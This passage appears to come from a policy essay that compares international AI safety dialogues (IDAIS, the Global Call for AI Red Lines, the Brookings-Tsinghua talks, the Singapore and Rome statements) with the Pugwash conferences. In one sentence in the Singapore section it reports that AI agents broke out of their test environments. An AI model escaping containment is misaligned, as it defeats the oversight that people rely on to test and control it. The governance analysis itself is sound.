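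The Global Call is the closer match for the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, and IDAIS for the Pugwash conferences, though IDAIS also partly resembles the manifesto because each meeting ends in a public statement. Russell and Einstein asked scientists to meet before the Pugwash conferences began, whereas the AI scientists had already met four times when the Global Call came out. The Call's signatories were also writing to governments rather than to other scientists.

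Slaughter and Chehade (2023) called for an AI Pugwash in July 2023, three months before the Ditchley meeting. They wanted philosophers, ethicists and humanitarians from every continent to take part as well as scientists, a mix that sounds more like the Global Call than IDAIS.

### Who takes part

IDAIS has published the names under its first four statements. The table counts them by place of work and by main employer. (Published versions of the lists differ by one or two names for some meetings, and some of the affiliations are newer than the signatures.)

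| | Oxford 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All signatories | 19 | 25 | 33 | 32 |
| Work in mainland China | 4 | 13 | 12 | 15 |
| Work in the United States or Canada | 9 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Work in Europe | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Work in Singapore | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Place of work unclear | 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Universities | 12 | 14 | 14 | 16 |
| Chinese state-backed research institutes | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
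| Companies | 0 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Non-profits and similar bodies | 4 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Governments and intergovernmental bodies | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Other, or no employer listed | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The Chinese share rose from about a fifth at Oxford to nearly half in Shanghai. The share is highest when the meeting is in China, so some of the increase comes from who can easily attend. Even so, IDAIS is better balanced than the first Pugwash conference, where only three or four of the 22 participants were Soviet.

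Fifty-eight people signed at least one of the four statements, and half of them signed only one. Seven signed all four: the conveners (Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, and the organisers Adam Gleave and Fynn Heide. Geoffrey Hinton, Fu Ying, Xue Lan and Robert Trager of Oxford have signed every listed statement since Beijing. These eleven are the core of the series. Tsinghua AIR also says the four conveners were at the London meeting, but does not name the other signatories.

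### How close the members are to their governments

Nearly all the Chinese signatories who don't work for a company work for a public university or a state-backed institute. These affiliations mean more in China than they would in a country where universities are independent of the state. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, explain that Chinese university presidents are generally party officials, and that professors are among the main people who bring policy ideas to the leadership.

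Four of the regular or early signatories are particularly well connected:

- Fu Ying, the former vice-minister, runs Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS).
- Xue Lan, the State Council adviser, chaired the expert committee whose 2021 ethical norms call for AI to stay under human control at all times.
- Andrew Yao received a public letter of praise from President Xi for his scientific work.
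- Yi Zeng sits on a national committee that helps to shape policy on AI governance.

All four helped to build the China AI Safety and Development Association, which opened in February 2025 as China's answer to the AI safety institutes of other countries. Its leaders say that it has the government's support. Singer and colleagues find this credible but cannot establish the exact relationship. They also think that Beijing backs the association mainly because it wants a seat in international discussions, and that at the time the association did not seem set up to test Chinese models. (Guest also wrote the 2023 advice for organisers of such dialogues with Heide, so this is a friendly source, which makes its doubts more convincing.)

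The Chinese government would probably listen to these people about what China should say abroad. It is less clear whether it would listen to them about what Zhipu or Alibaba are allowed to release, which matters more for red lines.

The Western signatories have closer ties to past governments than to present ones. Mary Robinson was president of Ireland, Sana Khareghani used to head the British government's Office for AI, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was a judge on California's supreme court. The only serving officials on the lists came from Singapore's media regulator and the OECD. No signatory lists a post in the US federal government. Bengio has the best official access of any Westerner, but it is to the United Nations and the governments behind the *International AI Safety Report*, and the White House has little interest in global governance of AI.

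### Company staff in the place of weapons scientists

Many of the scientists at Pugwash had worked on nuclear weapons or advised the officials who bought them. They knew what was feasible, and their governments were aware of this. Academics are in a weaker position with AI because a few companies hold the most capable models. Bengio, for example, can read what Anthropic publishes about an unreleased model but can't examine the model unless Anthropic lets him.

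The companies' own researchers are the obvious substitutes, but few have taken part in IDAIS. Only seven people from companies signed the four statements, and five work for firms that build large models: two from Zhipu, one from ByteDance, one from StepFun and one, Sam Bowman, from Anthropic. Nobody from OpenAI, Google or Meta signed. *Topics for Track IIs*, in which the Washington research group IAPS advises on what such talks should cover, also notes that few leaders of Chinese AI companies have spoken up about the gravest risks.

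The Global Call for AI Red Lines has the opposite mix. Its signatories include dozens of people from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, but they only signed a letter. The people who build America's strongest models are therefore mostly in the public campaign, while those who build China's are in the private talks. A Pugwash for AI would ideally include both groups in the same talks.

Company staff could put an agreement into effect more directly than any physicist could in 1964, which would be a large advantage. Suppose researchers from OpenAI and Zhipu agreed in private that neither firm should release a model with strong hacking skills until defenders had used it for 60 days. Each could take that to their chief executive, who could adopt it the following week without a treaty.

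Persuading one AI chief executive leaves every other company free to carry on, whereas a Soviet scientist who persuaded Brezhnev had persuaded the only customer for Soviet missiles. Company employees also have trade secrets to protect, and competition law may limit what rivals can agree about their products. It is also doubtful how far employees can dissent. In *Strange Stability*, an essay on the scientific myths of the nuclear age, Matias (2026) is scathing about insiders whom the media treat as heroes, but who keep profiting from an industry while they "mildly critique in public". That is harsh on people who may have risked something by signing, but a signature that an employer is happy to tolerate gives outsiders very little evidence of dissent.

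Company staff can probably do half of what the weapons scientists did at Pugwash, because they can explain what the systems do. But they are badly placed to argue for a limit that would cost their employer money, and most of the company signatories of the Global Call were not chosen by their firms to negotiate.

### The six tests

| Test | IDAIS | Global Call |
|---|---|---|
| Access to decision-makers on both sides | Good in Beijing, poor in Washington | Good at the United Nations, weak elsewhere |
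| Technical proposals that states can use | Partial, and improving | Poor |
| Independence from governments | Good in the West, partial in China | Good |
| Confidentiality | Good | Does not apply to a public letter |
| Continuity over years | Good for its age | Poor |
| A documented effect on an agreement | None yet | None yet |

IDAIS reports that its members presented two statements to senior Chinese officials, but mentions no equivalent meeting with American ones. This is its closest resemblance to early Pugwash, which was also better connected in Moscow than in Washington at first. IDAIS does not yet have a figure like Kissinger to connect it to Washington. Bengio described the Global Call to the UN Security Council, but the AI companies have no seat there, and the US government, which is a member, rejects the whole approach.

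The black boxes set a high standard for a technical proposal because Kennedy and Khrushchev could argue about how many there should be and on which side of an earthquake zone, and both sides moved. The Beijing lines gave leaders nothing similar to bargain over, since there is no halfway point between "unduly" and "not unduly". The London statement comes much closer, because two governments could negotiate the level of hacking skill that triggers a test, or the length of a delay. But the scientists have never put a number on any threshold, and a number would give negotiators something useful to disagree about. The Global Call's organisers deliberately left this work to others.

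Independence can be judged by whether participants can contradict their government and still come back. Yao told an official conference in Shanghai in 2024 that without action "we are going to be eliminated", which goes well beyond anything the Chinese government has said, and he returned the next year as one of the dialogue's leading figures. The London text is better evidence, because Beijing promotes open-source AI and Yao and Zhang signed a proposal that would delay the release of the strongest open-weight models. This contradicts Beijing only mildly, and no Chinese member seems to have used the dialogues to attack a Chinese policy directly. The Soviet delegates of 1967 went further when they disagreed with one another about missile defence in front of foreigners.

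What is said at IDAIS meetings seems to stay confidential, and no participant has published an account of who argued for what. This is good for candour, but it also means there is no equivalent of Gell-Mann's story about Millionshchikov, and so no evidence that anybody at an IDAIS meeting has changed their mind. Ending each meeting with a signed text may make changing one's mind harder, because scientists who have just signed a public position have a reason to defend it. Millionshchikov had several months to change his mind quietly.

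IDAIS compares well with Pugwash on continuity. It held five dialogues in two and a half years, through a change of US president and considerable hostility over chips. Pugwash held its first ten conferences at nearly the same pace, in a little over five years. But Pugwash scientists did much of their persuading at smaller meetings between conferences. The AI scientists also meet at places such as the World AI Conference and work together as co-authors, but IDAIS has announced no standing working group on a single problem such as verification. The Global Call has held workshops since its launch, mostly with different people each time.

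No government has attributed a decision to IDAIS or the Global Call. It is too early to hold this against IDAIS, because Pugwash had no such result after three years, and the black boxes did not appear in Khrushchev's letter until Pugwash's sixth year. On that timetable, IDAIS would have until the end of 2028 to produce one. The Global Call can be judged sooner because it set its own deadline.

### The argument for the likeness

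Nathan Gardels has made the fullest case for the comparison with Pugwash, in Noema, which he edits. He also co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the Venice dialogue. He argues that with both nuclear weapons and AI, the scientists who created the technology came to fear it most, while control passed to others who wanted to scale it up for profit or national advantage. He says money and security worries now favour "the most ambitious and least cautious". He concludes that only "disinterested scientists" who know the technology from the inside have a chance of correcting this.

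The first half of the argument holds up well. Hinton and Bengio did as much as anyone to create modern AI, so their alarm about it carries weight for the same reason Leo Szilard's did about nuclear weapons. Their role also makes them harder to dismiss as people who simply dislike technology.

Whether the AI scientists are "disinterested" is open to question. In three of their statements they asked for about a third of AI research spending to go to safety, or for independent funds of that size, and many of them run safety research groups that could receive the money. This conflict of interest doesn't make them wrong, but a sceptical official could cite it against them. Matias doubts that the nuclear scientists were so disinterested either, and describes a tradition of working behind the scenes with industry to gain influential posts in government and universities. If Matias is right, the AI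 scientists may resemble the nuclear scientists more closely than Gardels intended.

Gardels also gives a generous account of Pugwash's history, crediting it with influence on the test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the ABM Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. The evidence that it played a decisive part even in the ABM Treaty is mixed. Pugwash demonstrably passed an idea from one country's experts to another's, and a group could match that and still fall far short of the achievements Gardels lists.

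The scientists themselves have been more careful. In Beijing they credited "scientific and governmental coordination" with helping to avert a nuclear catastrophe, rather than crediting scientists alone. In London they cited the Chernobyl disaster, which they said had decimated the world's nuclear industry and still affects civilian nuclear power. That example is relevant to companies as much as to diplomats, because it suggests that an accident in one country could ruin the business everywhere. It may be the better comparison for AI, because an accident can happen without an enemy or an arms race.

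### The argument against it

David Edelman, a former White House official who takes part in a different set of US-China talks, gives the most important objection in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). The private sector invented AI with help from universities, and no state has a monopoly on it. When Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, their governments owned all the bombs concerned. A president who agreed to a limit on AI would have to impose it on companies with lawyers, lobbyists and customers.

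This is a real difference, but treaties have dealt with private companies before. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers private factories, and international inspectors visit them. The number of companies that matter at the frontier is also small. But people at those companies now need persuading too, and this is a weakness for IDAIS, which has hardly anybody from the American firms.

A second objection is that AI is harder to inspect than nuclear weapons. A missile silo stays in one place, but an AI model is a file whose abilities no instrument can measure. For this reason, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, want Washington and Beijing to treat their talks as a practical technical exchange rather than arms control. If they are right, Pugwash's work on treaties is the wrong precedent for the AI dialogues, though its conversations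 could still be a good one.

Another reply is that an AI agreement could start with what can be detected from abroad, as the 1963 test ban did by covering only the tests that each side could detect from outside. Anyone can buy access to a released model and test it. Large data centres show up in satellite pictures and electricity use, and an attack leaves traces on the victim's computers. None of this would reveal a secret model that a company used only internally, just as the 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests. Such an agreement would leave out much of what worries the scientists, but it might still be worth having.

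AI is changing faster than the weapons Pugwash dealt with. Eight years passed between Gell-Mann's 1964 paper in India and the ABM Treaty, and missiles were still the same kind of weapon at the end of that time. The London scientists forecast a serious change in what hackers could do within a year, and they were meeting about nine months after their previous dialogue. At that rate, most of the period a forecast covers can pass before the next meeting. Edelman says that Chinese officials, like American ones, now admit that the technology is moving faster than their government can.

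AI is developing so quickly that a slow change in official doctrine would be much less useful. Scientists could still influence governments faster than that, as Pugwash did when its black-box proposal reached Khrushchev in under four months. That happened because the participants already knew one another and their governments were already negotiating. The AI scientists also know one another, but their governments are barely negotiating.

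Nuclear specialists raise two further doubts. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security, calls the comparison between AI and a nuclear attack misleadingly simple, and warns that it could bring back the all-or-nothing thinking that drove some of the worst of the arms race. It prefers a comparison with nuclear winter, the slower and less direct damage that a nuclear war would do to the climate. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), which the Pugwash organiser Eugene Rabinowitch helped to found, also accepts that the nuclear analogy offers some lessons but stresses the differences. These doubts are mostly about what AI might do to the world, and have little bearing on whether scientists from rival countries should talk. If the harms are gradual and indirect, governments need scientists even more to notice them.

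A single forum also matters less now. Pugwash began as a rare channel between East and West (Kraft 2018), whereas American and Chinese experts now have several unofficial channels. Lim and Kok report that the two governments have also agreed to keep talking about AI safety. If IDAIS disappeared, much of the conversation would carry on elsewhere, but the standing of its members would be hard to replace because few other groups include the people who invented the technology.

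### The Brookings-Tsinghua talks

The strongest rival to IDAIS as an AI counterpart to Pugwash is a lower-profile series of unofficial talks on AI and national security. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua have held these talks since October 2019. They had completed 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). That is nearly three times as many meetings as IDAIS has held, over a period more than twice as long.

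The American participants are also closer to power than those in IDAIS, which has no one comparable to Pugwash's Kissinger and Wiesner. The South China Morning Post reports that Fu led the first three rounds with John Allen, a retired general who had commanded NATO's forces in Afghanistan, and that they discussed which targets AI weapons should never attack. Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, later led the American delegation, according to Xu (2025).

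The dialogues' products are modest but useful. Brookings lists parallel glossaries of AI terms and agreements on the importance of human control over nuclear decisions. The glossaries are useful because the English and Chinese texts of the IDAIS statements have differed more than once. At the fourteenth round, in Munich in February 2026, more than 40 people spent part of their time discussing what "loss of control" means, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round* (2026). The meaning was still unsettled when Xi used the phrase that July.

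Tech Policy Press credits the talks with helping to lay the groundwork for the first official US-China meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. This is the best-documented effect that any of these dialogues may have had, but Ryan Hass of Brookings, a regular participant, calls the meeting "shambolic" and says the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. The effect of the experts' agreement on nuclear decisions is harder to assess, because the understanding between Biden and Xi on the same subject had other likely causes.

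These talks lack the technical expertise that is IDAIS's strength. Their participants are mostly specialists in national security, who could not have written the London statement's advice on filtering biological data. Pugwash brought physicists and strategists together in the same meetings. Still, these talks and IDAIS are better seen as parts of one small community than as competitors. Fu belongs to both, and *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (Hass and Kahl, 2024) names the Berggruen Institute as one of two funders.

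Tsinghua CISS runs a similar series with Europeans. Its *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026) covers four rounds that it organised with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation group, in 2024 and 2025. These talks matter less for red lines because Europe has fewer frontier developers to restrain, but they would keep a channel open if Washington closed its own.

### Singapore, Rome and Asilomar

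The Singapore Consensus is an attempt to agree on research priorities instead of rules. In April 2025, Singapore's government brought together scientists, including some from American and Chinese universities, to list the safety problems most in need of work. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) updates the list, with sections on assessing the risk of losing control and on building secure environments for testing models. The focus on secure testing seems well chosen, since agents broke out of their test environments over the summer.

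Agreeing on research priorities is the part of Pugwash's work that needs the least trust, because rivals can agree that a question deserves study without agreeing on what to forbid or giving anything up. It also places no obligation on governments, since the contributors took part in a personal capacity and a list of priorities contains no commitments to break.

In July 2026 Nobel laureates and others met at the Vatican and adopted the Rome Declaration, published as the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026). The declaration follows the 1955 manifesto more closely than the Global Call does. It covers both nuclear weapons and AI, and closes with the manifesto's appeal to "remember your humanity, and forget the rest".

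In its most interesting passage, the laureates say that no organisation should start, and no government should permit, fully automated self-improvement without the means to monitor the system and halt it. The Beijing line requires only human approval, whereas the laureates require that someone be able to stop the process, which an inspector could at least demand to see demonstrated. They also call for a treaty against reckless use of AI in nuclear command systems, and for a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI. But they ask for much else, including the elimination of nuclear weapons within an agreed period, so a government that likes the passage on self-improvement has plenty of reasons not to endorse the rest.

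A conference at Asilomar in California that April drew more than 100 experts on nuclear and biological security, some of them from governments and AI companies. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) presents the resulting principles. The conference's secretariat adopted them based on the discussion, so participants did not sign them, which made them easier to write but gives them less authority than a signed statement.

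### Pugwash itself

Pugwash still exists but has played a small part in the AI debate so far, though it might seem the natural host for these dialogues. British Pugwash has republished the laureates' text as the *Rome Declaration* and invites the public to sign it. This is campaigning, not the private work that made the Pugwash conferences useful.

Pugwash does have something to offer on one narrow subject, the use of AI in nuclear command systems. Sun Chenghao, in the Tsinghua collection, thinks that a complete ban is unrealistic, and that the two countries should instead go through these systems step by step and work out which uses of AI both could rule out. That work needs people who understand early-warning radar and launch procedures at least as well as they understand language models. Most signatories of the IDAIS statements lack that expertise in nuclear systems, while Pugwash has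 been inviting people who have it since 1957.
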